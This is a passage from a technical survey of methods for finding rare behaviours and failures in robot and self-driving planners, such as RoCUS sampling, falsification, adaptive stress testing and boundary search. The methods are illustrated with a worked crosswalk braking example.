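and uses 1 as the target for β. The width again comes from α, this time with P(β ≥ 1 − √3σ) = α, because values can only lie below the target. To look for the smallest values of a behaviour, the tester reverses its sign first.

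### Near misses on the crosswalk

At 10 m/s, the crosswalk car needs 13.3 m to stop, and the pedestrian appears 40 m away on average, with a standard deviation of 8 m. The clearance is therefore normally distributed with a mean of 26.7 m and the same standard deviation. A tester who wants close calls sets the target to 0 and α to 0.01.

One encounter in a hundred has a clearance below 8.06 m, and practically none has one below −8.06 m. The band must therefore reach 8.06 m to either side of zero, which makes σ = 8.06/√3 = 4.65 m. Multiplying the two normal curves gives another normal curve, with

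mean = (26.7/8² + 0/4.65²) / (1/8² + 1/4.65²) = 6.7 m

and standard deviation 1/√(1/8² + 1/4.65²) = 4.0 m. In a typical sampled case the pedestrian appears at 20 m and the car stops with nearly seven metres to spare. That is much closer than usual, and still an encounter that will happen now and then. About 4.7% of the sampled cases are collisions, compared with 0.043% of all encounters.

The sample doesn't centre on zero because clearances near zero are so rare that the prior shifts it towards larger ones. A tester who wants smaller clearances can lower α. At α = 0.001, the sampled clearances centre on 0.7 m, with a standard deviation of 1.3 m. With α = 0.01, using maximal mode to ask for the smallest possible clearance makes little difference, giving an average of about 6.5 m.

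### The sampler, step by step

The formula gives the answer directly for the crosswalk, but for a real planner the tester can find w(t) only by running the planner on t. The *Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, a standard tool in statistics, can sample from a distribution under these conditions. It moves randomly through the test cases so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its weight. RoCUS applies it as follows.

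1. Run the planner on random test cases to see how b is distributed, and compute σ from α.
2. Pick a starting case t at random, run the planner and compute w(t).
3. Propose a new case t′ by changing t a little, for example by shifting each obstacle slightly.
4. Run the planner on t′ and compute w(t′).
5. Compute the acceptance ratio a = w(t′) q(t | t′) / (w(t) q(t′ | t)), where q(t′ | t) is the probability of proposing t′ from t.
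6. If a is at least 1, move to t′. Otherwise move there with probability a, and stay at t if the move fails. Record the current case either way, so a case where the chain stays put enters the sample again.
7. Repeat from step 3, and at the end discard the early cases, which still depend on the starting point.

Suppose the chain is at a crosswalk encounter with a clearance of 10 m, and the proposed next encounter has a clearance of 6 m. The new encounter is only 0.31 times as probable in the operating distribution, but it fits the target 4.4 times as well. The product is 1.37, which is above 1, so the chain moves. A proposal to go from 6 m back to 10 m has the inverse ratio, 0.73, so it is accepted about three times in four. These acceptance rates give the sample the right proportions. Encounters at 6 m should be 1.37 times as frequent as encounters at 10 m, and when they are, the chain moves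 equally often in each direction, so the proportions don't change. The calculation uses only ratios of weights, so the tester doesn't need to know how common the behaviour is overall.

The crosswalk calculation leaves out q, which is correct when the sampler is equally likely to propose a step and its reverse. This condition fails near the edge of the allowed range. Zhou and colleagues move each obstacle coordinate by a normally distributed step with standard deviation 0.1 and keep it between −0.7 and 0.7. From 0.7, half of the possible steps would leave the range, so the rest become twice as likely. The sampler therefore proposes a step from 0.7 to 0.6 about 1.7 times as often as the step back. Without the correction in step 5, the sample would contain too few obstacles near the edge.

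When a planner uses random numbers, RoCUS also samples those numbers, u. The weight becomes p(t) p(u) exp(−(b(t, u) − b\*)² / 2σ²), and the sampler proposes a new t and u and accepts or rejects them as a pair. A rapidly exploring random tree, one of the planners that Zhou and colleagues tested, searches for a path by picking random points and trying to connect each one to a growing tree. This complicates the sampling because the number of points needed is not known beforehand. The sampler therefore keeps a list of the points used so far, perturbs them at each step, and adds a new one whenever the planner needs more than the list holds.

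The same approach can handle chance in the surroundings, such as how far an object slides when the robot pushes it, as long as the simulator can replay it. For a real robot, where chance events can't be replayed, Zhou and colleagues suggest treating a single run as if it were deterministic, or averaging b over several runs, but they tried neither. Sampling u also means that a case can enter the sample because the planner drew unlucky random numbers in an ordinary situation, so a tester should rerun the case with new numbers before attributing the behaviour to the situation.

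### A point robot among obstacles

In the first experiment, a robot the size of a point crosses a square arena from the lower left to the upper right corner. The arena is 2.4 units wide, and fifteen randomly placed points determine the shapes of the obstacles, so a test case consists of 30 coordinates. If the robot hits an obstacle, it slides along it.

The test covered three planners. The first was the random tree, and the second was the imitation planner, which learned from smoothed versions of the tree's paths. Smoothing repeatedly moves each point to the midpoint of its two neighbours, unless this would cause a collision. The imitation planner has no memory, and it gets stuck at an obstacle in about 10% of runs. It chooses among 100 headings because going left or right around an obstacle can both be correct, and a network trained to output a single angle would tend to average the two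 and steer straight into the obstacle.

The third was a dynamical-system planner, a hand-written method that starts with a velocity pointing at the goal and bends it near obstacles. A function Γ equals 1 on an obstacle's surface and grows with distance from it. The planner multiplies the part of the velocity that points towards the obstacle by 1 − 1/Γ and the part along the surface by 1 + 1/Γ. At the surface, the first factor is zero, so the robot can only slide along it.

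The second experiment used a robot arm with seven joints. The table below gives Zhou and colleagues' averages for both experiments, first over random test cases and then over sampled ones. The learned planner is the imitation planner in the arena and a reinforcement-learning planner on the arm. Legibility in the arena measures how closely the robot's heading matches the direction of its goal.

| Behaviour and target | Dynamical system | Learned planner | Random tree |
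|---|---|---|---|
| Arena: jerk in thousandths, 0 | 1.84 → 1.46 | 0.695 → 0.319 | 0.424 → 0.279 |
| Arena: deviation from straight line, 0 | 0.256 → 0.084 | 0.378 → 0.301 | 0.470 → 0.162 |
| Arena: legibility, minimal | 0.819 → 0.650 | 0.877 → 0.784 | 0.798 → 0.669 |
| Arena: obstacle clearance, 0 | 0.309 → 0.229 | 0.262 → 0.218 | 0.312 → 0.241 |
| Arena: obstacle clearance, maximal | 0.309 → 0.611 | 0.262 → 0.387 | 0.312 → 0.442 |
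| Arm: deviation from straight line, 0 | 0.980 → 0.913 | 0.858 → 0.762 | 1.223 → 0.897 |
| Arm: distance the hand travels, 0 | 0.934 → 0.623 | 0.958 → 0.691 | 3.741 → 1.192 |

All 21 averages moved towards the target, so the sampler works as intended. When Zhou and colleagues asked for nearly straight runs, the average deviation fell by about two-thirds for the two hand-written planners but by only a fifth for the imitation planner. The imitation planner seems to drive straight in few arenas.

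The straight runs also showed the learned planner's tendency to go left and how close it came to obstacles. The two hand-written planners favoured neither side. Zhou and colleagues attribute the leftward tendency to chance in training. Retraining the network several times would test this, because if chance is the cause, some of the retrained networks should favour the right.

Comparing obstacle positions in the arenas that produced each behaviour with those in random arenas shows which conditions go with that behaviour. The random tree went straight when there was an open diagonal corridor with obstacles on both sides, as expected. The dynamical-system planner tended to go straight when the corridor also had obstacles at both ends. This unexpected result comes from a known flaw called the tail effect, in which the planner keeps bending the robot's path around an obstacle that the robot has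 already passed. When an obstacle is in the right place, this pull keeps the robot on a straight line.

For the dynamical-system planner, the arenas found for low clearance had obstacles crowded around the start and the goal, so the robot had to squeeze past them. When the target was high clearance, the obstacles formed a single clump in the middle, which the robot could avoid by turning hard to one side. An engineer might have guessed both patterns, but the tail effect is harder to predict from the equations.

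### A seven-joint arm and a repair

The arm stands beside a table with a T-shaped divider. The arm starts above the table and has to reach a random point under the divider, on the left or the right. A test case is the three coordinates of that point.

When Zhou and colleagues asked for runs with little hand movement, the targets sampled for the random-tree planner were mostly on the left. The divider is symmetrical but the arm is not, so the arm can reach some targets on the left by following a straight line in the space of joint values from its starting posture, while every target on the right needs at least one intermediate posture. The reinforcement-learning planner had learned efficient movements for both sides, and in a trial with 2,000 targets it never started by moving noticeably in the wrong direction.

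The dynamical-system planner reached its target in fewer than 15% of runs, although it succeeded every time when it steered only the hand. Zhou and colleagues sampled targets for which the hand ended up as close as possible, and all the successes were on the left. This suggested that on the right, the planner kept the hand clear of the divider but the forearm or elbow caught on the edge. They doubled the planner's margin from the divider's edges to 20 cm, which forces the whole arm further out. They report a drastic improvement and show that the sampled targets now lie on both sides, but they don't give the new success rate.

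This is their best evidence that sampled cases lead to a useful change, though the sampler was hardly necessary. With a success rate just under 15%, a hundred random targets would have produced about a dozen successes, and a plot would have shown them all on the left. RoCUS is more useful when the interesting cases are rarer. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) describes a method that also automates the repair. It samples failures that are likely and severe, such as a drone swarm losing its connections, and then changes the system to prevent them.

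### Why not take the top few of many random runs?

The simplest alternative to RoCUS is to run the planner on N random test cases and keep the k that show the behaviour most strongly. Zhou and colleagues tried this on the dynamical-system planner, looking for straight runs. With a small N, the selected arenas did not show the diagonal corridor clearly. With a large N, the corridor was completely open and the obstacles at its ends disappeared, so a tester would not have noticed the tail effect.

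In the crosswalk example, increasing N makes the selected encounters less typical. If the tester keeps the ten encounters with the smallest clearances out of 1,000 random ones, nearly all the clearances are below about 8 m and they average around 5 m, which is a reasonable set of close calls. If the tester keeps the ten smallest out of a million, all of them are violent collisions in which the pedestrian appears less than about 6 m away.

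But this happens only because k stays at ten. A tester who always keeps the top 1% gets the same kind of case however large N is, and k/N means nearly the same thing as α in RoCUS. Zhou and colleagues object that a good N is hard to find, but a tester who fixes k/N has only one number to choose, as in RoCUS.

The other two objections to top-k selection hold up better. A cut-off treats every case above it alike and discards one that falls just short, whereas the weight in RoCUS fades gradually. A cut-off also wastes runs, since keeping 5,000 cases at a share of 1% takes 500,000 runs. In the experiments, RoCUS ran 10,000 steps and discarded the first 5,000, which left the same number of cases for a fiftieth of the runs, apart from those needed to set σ. The saving is smaller than this suggests, because neighbouring cases in the chain resemble each other and a failed move records the old case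 again, so 5,000 recorded cases carry less information than 5,000 independent ones. Top-k selection is simpler and may be good enough for a behaviour that occurs in one run in ten, but on a slow simulator it is impractical for one that occurs in one run in 10,000.

### What the sampler depends on

The samples are only as representative as the operating distribution the tester supplies. If pedestrians on the crosswalk actually appear at 30 m on average instead of 40 m, the collision rate is 1.9% instead of 0.043%. With the same α, the sampled cases would then centre on a pedestrian at 13.4 m, at the edge of a collision, instead of one at 20 m. A tester who assumed 40 m would therefore present mild close calls as representative.

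Because the distribution is an explicit input, a tester can swap in the distribution of a new city and sample again. This is useful because learned planners often behave unpredictably outside the conditions of their training. The experiments, however, hardly tested this part of the method. Zhou and colleagues drew obstacles and targets uniformly, so p(t) was the same for every case and cancelled out of the acceptance ratio. The samples looked ordinary only because ordinary arenas outnumber strange ones. No experiment tested how the method weighs common situations against rare ones, such as the pedestrian against the farm animal in the example.

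Running time is a second limit. The 10,000 steps took one to three hours on a consumer graphics card, roughly a third of a second to a second each. The CARLA scenarios that Shekar and Arab ran took 20 to 25 seconds each, so the same chain would need between two and three days for one behaviour of one planner. Ten machines running chains in parallel would still need over 30 hours to produce 5,000 usable cases, because each chain has to discard its own first 5,000. Zhou and colleagues say that these step counts are conservative and that several thousand steps are usually enough.

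Both test domains are also small, with 30 coordinates in one and three in the other. Booth and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this kind of sampling was an open problem in high-dimensional spaces and that Bayes-TrEx was limited to low-dimensional ones. Traffic in which several road users each make a decision every half-second is far larger than either domain.

The hardest problem to notice is a cluster of cases that the chain never reaches. Suppose the crosswalk car has a second fault and fails to brake for pedestrians who appear between 59 and 61 m away, perhaps because its camera mistakes them for a sign. A chain sampling close calls around 20 m would have to cross the safe distances in between to find this fault. At 40 m, the weight is already more than 200,000 times smaller than at 20 m, so a chain that moves a few metres at a time will almost certainly never get across. Restarting the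 chain at a random distance would place it between 59 and 61 m less than once in a hundred tries.

Zhou and colleagues checked their chains by plotting the behaviour value at each step, and the value settled quickly. Such a plot can't show whether a chain has missed a cluster, because a chain that stays in one cluster also looks settled. However, they did restart the sampler many times to confirm the leftward bias. On the arm, the chain could easily cross from one side to the other because the two target regions are only 10 cm apart and a sideways step has a standard deviation of 10 cm.

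In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) ran several sampling chains to find separate clusters of failures. Their sampler also uses gradients, which show how a small change in the test case would change the outcome, so it can take long steps in a useful direction. On a pendulum, a driving scenario and a lunar lander, it needed fewer simulations and covered more of the parameter space than black-box methods. However, it requires a differentiable simulator, and Zhou and colleagues had avoided gradients because most simulators aren't differentiable. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) uses approximate samples of failures to estimate how often failures occur. Sampling rare behaviours is also an open problem for language models. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun,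 Johnson and colleagues (2026) found no method for it that was both efficient and faithful to the true distribution.

### Do the examples help people predict a robot?

All this is meant to improve people's understanding. In MIT News' *More transparency and understanding into machine behaviors* (2021), Serena Booth said that people should be able to predict how such systems will act and, most critically, to anticipate and get around their failures. *RoCUS* states that the method lets people build better mental models of robots.

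Nobody tested in the experiments whether seeing the samples helps people predict a planner's behaviour. The evidence is that Zhou and colleagues, who built the planners and know robotics well, noticed things in the samples that they had not expected. This shows that the examples can help experts find faults, but not that a warehouse worker who sees twenty sampled rollouts will predict the next one any better. In his thesis, Zhou says that a fundamental property of a good explanation is that people can accurately infer a model's general behaviour from it, and RoCUS should be judged by the same standard.

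A simple study could test whether sampled rollouts help people predict what the robot will do. One group would watch sampled rollouts and another would watch the same number of random ones. Both groups would then predict what the robot would do in new test cases. These cases should come from both the operating distribution and the sampled one, because the sampled examples might improve predictions for unusual cases but worsen them for everyday ones.

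Sampled everyday cases can mislead people about how common a behaviour is. On the crosswalk, about one in 21 sampled encounters ends in a collision, while the true rate is about one in 2,300. Someone who takes the sample as typical driving will think the car about 110 times more dangerous than it is. Booth and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which people see no bad examples and come to trust a system too much. People cannot correct either mistake from the sample, because the sampler does not compute how common the behaviour is.

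## How are failures found, and which failures are worth finding?

In falsification, testers usually want to make the planner break a requirement in as few simulations as possible. With most tools, the tester writes the requirement as a formula, which the tool uses to score how close each rollout came to breaking it. An optimiser uses the scores so far to propose the next test case, and the process repeats until a score drops below zero, which means a violation, or the budget runs out.

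### Turning a requirement into a score

Testers often write requirements in *signal temporal logic*, which adds time to ordinary logic. Its main operators are □, "at every moment", and ◇, "at some moment", and either can have a time limit. Humeniuk and Khomh (2025), in *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, test a drone that has to stay more than 1.5 m away from every obstacle. If s(t) is the distance to the nearest obstacle at time t, the requirement is

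□ (s(t) > 1.5).

The score, known as *robustness*, is the smallest margin over the whole flight:

ρ = minₜ s(t) − 1.5.

A flight whose closest approach is 2.1 m scores 0.6. One that comes within 1.2 m scores −0.3, which is a violation.

For ◇, the score is the largest value over time, because the condition only has to hold at one moment. For "and", it is the smaller of the two scores, and for "or", the larger. With these rules, a program can score nested requirements. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which gives the results of a yearly competition between falsification tools, lists one such requirement for a line of five cars, with the form □◇□(gap ≥ 8). After every moment in the first 65 seconds, the last two cars must, within 30 seconds, begin a five-second stretch in which they stay at least 8 units apart.

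Taking the smaller of two scores causes a problem when their units differ. If a car is 20 km/h below its speed limit and 1,000 revolutions per minute below its engine limit, the combined score is 20. The engine can come several hundred revolutions per minute closer to its limit without changing the score, so the optimiser cannot detect this progress. ForeSee, one of the tools in the competition, avoids the comparison by working on one part of the formula at a time.

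The formula also has to include every requirement that matters. A car that never moves satisfies "never hit anything", so testers add a ◇ requirement that the car reach its destination.

### Evolving test cases

*Evolutionary search*, also called a genetic algorithm, keeps a population of test cases, each written as a list of numbers, and repeats four steps.

1. Run the planner on each test case and score the rollout.
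2. Choose parents, giving the test cases that came closest to failure a better chance.
3. Make new test cases by crossover, which takes some numbers from one parent and the rest from another, and by mutation, which changes a few numbers at random.
4. Keep the best of the old and new test cases and start again.

Suppose in one crosswalk test a pedestrian appears close to the car on a dry road, and in another a pedestrian appears far away on an icy road. The car barely stops in time in both. Crossover can combine the short distance with the ice, and then the car hits the pedestrian.

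*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) used evolutionary search to test the planner of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. The planner is mostly structured code. It classifies each moment as one of 14 scenes, such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights, and runs that scene's sequence of small programs to work out the trajectory. Kim and colleagues read the code and found 80 possible changes from one scene to another. They combined the changes they could reproduce in the simulator with 32 behaviours of other vehicles, and the search then mutated those behaviours. A test counted as hazardous if the car collided, got stuck or failed to complete its trip.

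The search ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours. This ratio is not a failure rate, because the search picked tests for being dangerous. Kim and colleagues traced the hazardous behaviours by hand to 15 causes and patched four of them, and those faults disappeared without any side effects that they could see. They also report finding more critical scenarios than two baseline algorithms did in the same time. The search loop would work just as well on a learned planner, but a tester could not read the scene changes from the planner's code or patch the faulty lines.

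How a test case is encoded also affects the search. In the drone tests, each case is a list of 19 numbers that specifies how many boxes there are, up to three, and their positions, sizes and angles. Many such lists put the boxes where the drone never comes near them, and each simulation takes four to five minutes. Humeniuk and Khomh therefore trained a neural network to provide a better encoding.

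They first ran a genetic algorithm that scored each layout by the length of the path that a standard planning algorithm finds around the boxes, which takes less compute than running the drone simulator. Fifty runs produced 10,000 layouts, most of which should force long detours. They then trained a variational autoencoder on these layouts. This network translates each layout into a different list of 19 numbers, called a latent vector, and back again. Training arranges the latent vectors so that a random one translates into a layout resembling the 10,000, and a small change to the vector gives a similar layout. A second genetic algorithm then searched the latent vectors, this time using the drone simulator.

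Humeniuk and Khomh did the same for a system that keeps a car in its lane. They described each road with 17 numbers for its curvature and used the sharpest bend as the quick-to-compute score. Across the two systems, they report that their searches found 3 to 4.5 times more diverse failures than searches on the original lists. Some of this gain probably comes from the training layouts, which they had already selected for difficulty using the score. The choice of score also limits what the search can find. If the drone reacted badly to a single box far off to one side, the search would seldom produce that layout, because the box forces no detour.

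### Building a failure piece by piece

Even one pedestrian who makes a choice every half-second has trillions of possible walks. *Planning-based search* avoids simulating each walk from the beginning. It treats the pedestrian's choices as controls on the traffic and uses robot path-finding algorithms to look for a sequence of choices that leads to a crash.

The program tries one choice, simulates only the next half-second and saves the result. It can then go back to any saved moment and try a different choice from there. The saved moments form a tree, so if two walks share the same first six seconds, the program simulates those seconds only once. The search ends when any branch contains a collision.

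*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) reviews many methods of this kind and points out two limits. The methods suit events that happen during a run, but not fixed surroundings such as the positions of obstacles. They also need requirements that a run can violate before it ends. For example, a collision after six seconds violates "never hit anything", but a car that has not reached its goal after six seconds may still get there.

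Their own method, whose journal version came out in May 2026, keeps the tree, but each node is a complete test case with its whole rollout, and each branch is a change to the surroundings, such as moving one or more obstacles. The program can still reuse much of the simulation. If the car first detects the moved obstacle after 20 seconds, the first 20 seconds of the old rollout remain correct, and the program simulates only the rest.

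Elimelech and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that drives along a winding track with a laser scanner. Its controller is a neural network that learned by reinforcement. The search had to place three round obstacles so that the car would crash. They ran each method 20 times and measured the average effort to find the first failure:

| Method | Test cases tried | Calls to the network |
|---|---|---|
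| Random placement | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| Tree of test cases, unguided | 135 | 7,192 |
| Tree of test cases, fully guided | 89 | 4,524 |

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to choose the next test. The fully guided tree usually extends the test case in which the car came closest to crashing. In one step out of five, it instead extends the case most similar to a randomly drawn one, to avoid getting stuck.

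The genetic algorithm tried more test cases than random placement, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With random tests, the number of tries before the first failure has a standard deviation about as large as its mean, so an average of 182 over 20 searches is uncertain by about 41. That uncertainty is also large compared with Bayesian optimisation's improvement over random placement, which was 59 fewer test cases. The best tree used 93 fewer, which is less likely to be due to chance. Its advantage in network calls is larger because it also reuses parts of old rollouts.

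### Severe failures and likely ones

At 10 m/s, the most likely failure on the crosswalk has the pedestrian at a distance d just under the stopping distance of 13.3 m. An optimiser that keeps lowering the clearance after the first violation moves the pedestrian closer until d is near 0, which is the most severe failure and calls for a different repair.

If the pedestrian appears 2 m away, the car hits them at the full 10 m/s, before it has begun to brake. A faster reaction cannot prevent the collision, because braking alone takes 8.3 m. To stop in time, the car would have to approach at no more than 2.7 m/s, about 10 km/h. The repair is therefore to make the car slow down before any crosswalk where a person could step out unseen.

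If the pedestrian appears at 13.2 m, reacting a tenth of a second sooner prevents the collision by shortening the stopping distance to 12.3 m. This small repair would prevent about 37% of all collisions at this crosswalk. Pedestrians who appear within 2 m account for only about one collision in 400, so an engineer who studied only the most severe failure would slow every trip and might never look at the reaction time.

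But the most likely failure is also the mildest. When the pedestrian appears at 13.2 m, the car hits them at 1.3 m/s. A pedestrian at 10 m is about a quarter as likely as one at 13.3 m, but the car hits them at 6.3 m/s. A tester can account for both likelihood and severity by multiplying the probability of each distance by the energy of the impact, which grows with the square of the speed. For distances d between 5 m and 13.3 m, the squared impact speed is 12 × (13.3 − d). The product peaks at d = 11.1 m, where the car hits the pedestrian at 5.2 m/s, so by this measure the failure most worth finding is neither the most severe nor the most likely.

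### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues built likelihood into the search itself in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). In *adaptive stress testing*, a reinforcement learner controls the surroundings instead of the vehicle. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's sudden step or an error in a sensor reading, and the simulator advances. In its basic form, the reward has three parts:

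- log p(xₜ) for each disturbance xₜ, so unlikely disturbances cost more;
- 0 when the run reaches a failure;
- −α − β × (miss distance) when the run ends without one.

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward for a run that ends in failure is the log-probability of everything that led to it. The learner maximizes this reward by finding the most likely failure. The penalty α has to be large, or the learner would do best by choosing ordinary, harmless disturbances. The β term gives a near miss a higher reward than a wide one, which guides the learner before it has caused its first crash.

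The crosswalk example has only one disturbance, the distance d. The log-probability of a pedestrian at 2 m is 5.7 lower than at 13.3 m. A learner that has found the collision at 2 m can therefore still improve its reward by moving the pedestrian farther from the car, up to 13.3 m.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied the method to road traffic in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). In their simulation, a car following a simple hand-written driving rule approached a crosswalk, and the learner controlled the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's sensors. They used a penalty that grows with a disturbance's distance from its average, instead of the log-probability. They compared Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of disturbances and spends more runs on promising branches, with a neural network trained to choose disturbances. The neural network found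 collisions that were more likely to occur, and it called the simulator less often.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes two weaknesses of adaptive stress testing. The method tended to find crashes that the car could not have avoided, and it kept finding the same types of failure. Both problems also affect other guided searches.

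### Crashes that the planner could not avoid

An adversarial car can always cause a crash by swerving into the car being tested, which reveals nothing about the tested car's planner. A likelihood term discourages such manoeuvres, but it needs a good model of how people drive. It also doesn't rule out crashes that are likely but unavoidable, such as when children run out from between parked cars.

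Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, use explicit rules instead. They tested two learned driving controllers on a simulated two-lane motorway with one adversarial car. After each collision, a program checks whether the adversary cut in or braked when the gap was too small, or accelerated into the tested car from behind. If it did any of these, the collision is invalid. When a car at speed v_f follows another at speed v_l in the same lane, the smallest acceptable gap in metres is

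0.2 v_f + (v_f² − v_l²)/10 + 5.

The first term is the distance covered during a 0.2 s reaction time. The second is the difference between the two cars' braking distances at 5 m/s², and the third is a 5 m margin.

Humeniuk and colleagues used 3,000 of their 4,000 tests to train an adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary received a large bonus for a valid collision and a penalty for an invalid one that resulted from an unsafe gap. In the other 1,000 tests, a genetic algorithm replayed the adversary's recorded actions from new starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds, and the tested car reacted to each new situation. Over at least ten repetitions, the combined method found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained adversary did alone.

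Humeniuk and colleagues also compared two simpler baselines. One was a genetic algorithm that fixed all the adversary's actions before the run, and the other was an earlier learned adversary that could react to the tested car but earned the same reward for every collision. The genetic algorithm produced more valid failures. They think this is because the earlier adversary's reward did not target valid collisions. If so, how success was defined mattered more here than whether the adversary could react.

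Which collisions count as "valid" depends on the numbers in the rules. When both cars drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the formula requires a gap of 10 m, which the following car covers in 0.4 s. A car with the half-second reaction time of the crosswalk example would need 17.5 m by the same formula, so some of the "valid" collisions would be unavoidable for it.

Validity rules can also discard failures that engineers should see. The crash with the pedestrian who appears 2 m away is unavoidable by then, so a rule based only on available reaction time would discard it, even though the car could have avoided it by approaching more slowly. Setting such cases aside for separate review is safer than deleting them.

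### Many copies of one failure

Once a search has found a failure, slightly altered versions of that test case usually fail too and score well, so the population of test cases clusters around the first failure. Kim and colleagues found 520 hazardous behaviours that came from only 15 causes, an average of about 35 per cause.

The simplest remedy is to remove near-copies, which Humeniuk and colleagues do twice. During the genetic search, they drop a new test case if its starting conditions differ from an earlier one's by less than 1.5% per parameter on average. After the search, they compare the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before each collision, and count two very similar endings as one failure. They set the threshold for "very similar" using about 100 scenarios they had sorted by hand.

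Two crashes can differ in all these numbers and still unfold in the same way. Humeniuk and colleagues therefore also describe each crash as a sequence of events, such as "the adversary cuts in, the adversary brakes, collision". They measure the distance between two sequences by the smallest number of events that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. They then link each crash to its nearest neighbours, and a clustering algorithm divides the resulting network into densely connected groups. This sorted about 200 distinct failures per controller into about 12 groups, few enough for an engineer to watch an example of each. In one group, the tested car followed the adversary into a lane change and hit it. In another, the tested car failed to brake when the car ahead slowed down.

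The number of groups depends on the list of events, just as a coverage score depends on the list of bins. The list also describes only what the cars did, so two crashes with the same events may have different causes inside the planner, and one cause may produce several sequences. Kim and colleagues sorted their 520 cases into 156 groups, then had to analyze the causes to reduce these to 15, a step that is much harder with a learned planner.

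Another remedy is to make variety part of the search's goal, as MAP-Elites does by keeping the best test case for each of many kinds of behaviour.

### When random testing does as well

The 2026 ARCH competition directly compared falsification tools with random testing. Eight tools tried to break requirements on simulated control systems, including an automatic gearbox, a pacemaker and the line of five cars. None of these systems is a learned motion planner, so the results are only indirect evidence about planners. Each tool had ten attempts at a requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Khandait then independently checked the reported violations wherever the competition's software allowed it. Some failed this check, partly because one tool, FalCAuN, ignores some of what happens between the moments it samples.

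Khandait and colleagues also report results for uniform random testing. In the part of the competition with a fixed input format, excluding five synthetic systems, it found violations of 15 of the 24 requirements in all ten attempts and of four more in some attempts. In the other part, where the tools could choose the shape of the inputs, random testing found a violation of one requirement on the five cars in every attempt, after about 15 simulations on average. ForeSee found no violation of that requirement in any of its ten attempts.

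Random testing never broke the remaining five requirements, but at least one tool broke four of them. Under one of these four, the car with the automatic gearbox must stay below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. Breaking it takes high throttle and little braking throughout, a combination that random inputs rarely produce. GLLMPro, which uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs, broke the requirement on its first simulation in all ten attempts. Its prompts included the original signal names, so the model could use information about throttles and brakes from its training.

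Random testing also failed to find a violation of the nested requirement on the gap between the last two cars. CRLFal, a tool based on reinforcement learning, found one in eight of ten attempts, after about 44 simulations on average. No tool found a violation of the fifth requirement, which concerns a steam condenser. Khandait and colleagues declared no winner because no tool performed better than all the others in every case. Some tools also needed separate tuning for each experiment, which the simulation counts don't include.

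How many tests a better search can save over random testing depends largely on how common the failure is. Random testing needs 1/p tests on average to find a failure with probability p. The car on the winding track crashed in about one random test in 182, so a better search could save at most 181 tests on average. For a failure that occurs once in a million tests, it could save almost a million.

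A search can also find more failures without finding more kinds of failure. Humeniuk and colleagues reran the second stage of their method with random starting conditions instead of the genetic algorithm. For one of the two controllers, the genetic algorithm found 31% more failures. Across both, it found only about 10% more groups of failures, and the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that the genetic algorithm explored about as widely as random sampling.

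Guided search can even miss the most common failure. Suppose again that the crosswalk car also fails to brake for pedestrians who appear between 59 and 61 m away. Everywhere else, the closer the pedestrian appears, the smaller the clearance, so an optimiser that starts at 40 m and follows the score moves towards 0 and misses this fault. Pedestrians appear in that range in 0.44% of encounters, so the fault is ten times as common as all the short-distance collisions combined. Random sampling from the operating distribution would find it after about 225 runs on average.

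## Where does a small change in the situation change what the planner does?

Suppose a car approaching the crosswalk at 10 m/s hits a pedestrian who appears 10 m ahead but stops for one who appears 20 m ahead. The outcome must change somewhere in between, and a tester can find where quickly by repeatedly halving the interval. With the pedestrian at 15 m the car stops, at 12.5 m it collides, and at 13.75 m it stops. Five tests in total therefore place the change between 12.5 and 13.75 m (the formula gives 13.3 m). Seven more would locate it to within a centimetre, whereas a grid with one-centimetre steps from 10 to 20 m needs about 1,000 tests.

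*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) sorts test outcomes into a few kinds, such as completing a mission or colliding. It defines a *performance boundary* as a place where a small change in the test case changes the outcome from one kind to another.

A tester learns more from a test near a boundary than from other tests because its result is harder to predict. A test with two equally likely outcomes yields one bit of information. If the tester is already 99.9% sure that the car will stop, the test yields 0.011 bits on average, so it takes almost 90 such tests to learn as much.

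The results of boundary tests are also the first to change when the planner changes. Suppose retraining slows the car's reaction from 0.5 s to 0.6 s, and it now needs 14.3 m to stop. The results at 10 m and 20 m stay the same, but at 13.75 m the car now collides. When two nearly identical cases end differently, an engineer can look for the cause in the few details that differ.

Boundary cases are a poor guide to ordinary driving, however. Only about one pedestrian in 4,500 appears between 12.5 and 13.75 m.

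### A failure that halving never finds

Suppose a learned planner also hits pedestrians who appear between 30.5 and 31.5 m away. About 2.6% of pedestrians appear in that range, so these collisions would be roughly 60 times as common as all the short-distance collisions.

Repeatedly halving the interval never finds it, because every test after the first two lies between 10 and 20 m. A wider starting interval doesn't help. With a collision at 10 m and a stop at 50 m, the first midpoint is 30 m, where the car stops, so the search continues at shorter distances.

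If the planner collides at one end of a range and stops at the other, the tester knows only that the outcome changes an odd number of times in between, and repeatedly halving the range finds one of these changes. If the planner stops at both 20 m and 40 m, the outcome may not change in between, or it may change twice. To rule out a one-metre band where the outcome differs, the tester has to leave no gap wider than a metre, which takes 40 tests between 20 and 60 m. That is feasible with one parameter but not with ten, so a practical method has to divide its tests between known boundaries and untested regions.

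### Mullins's underwater vehicles

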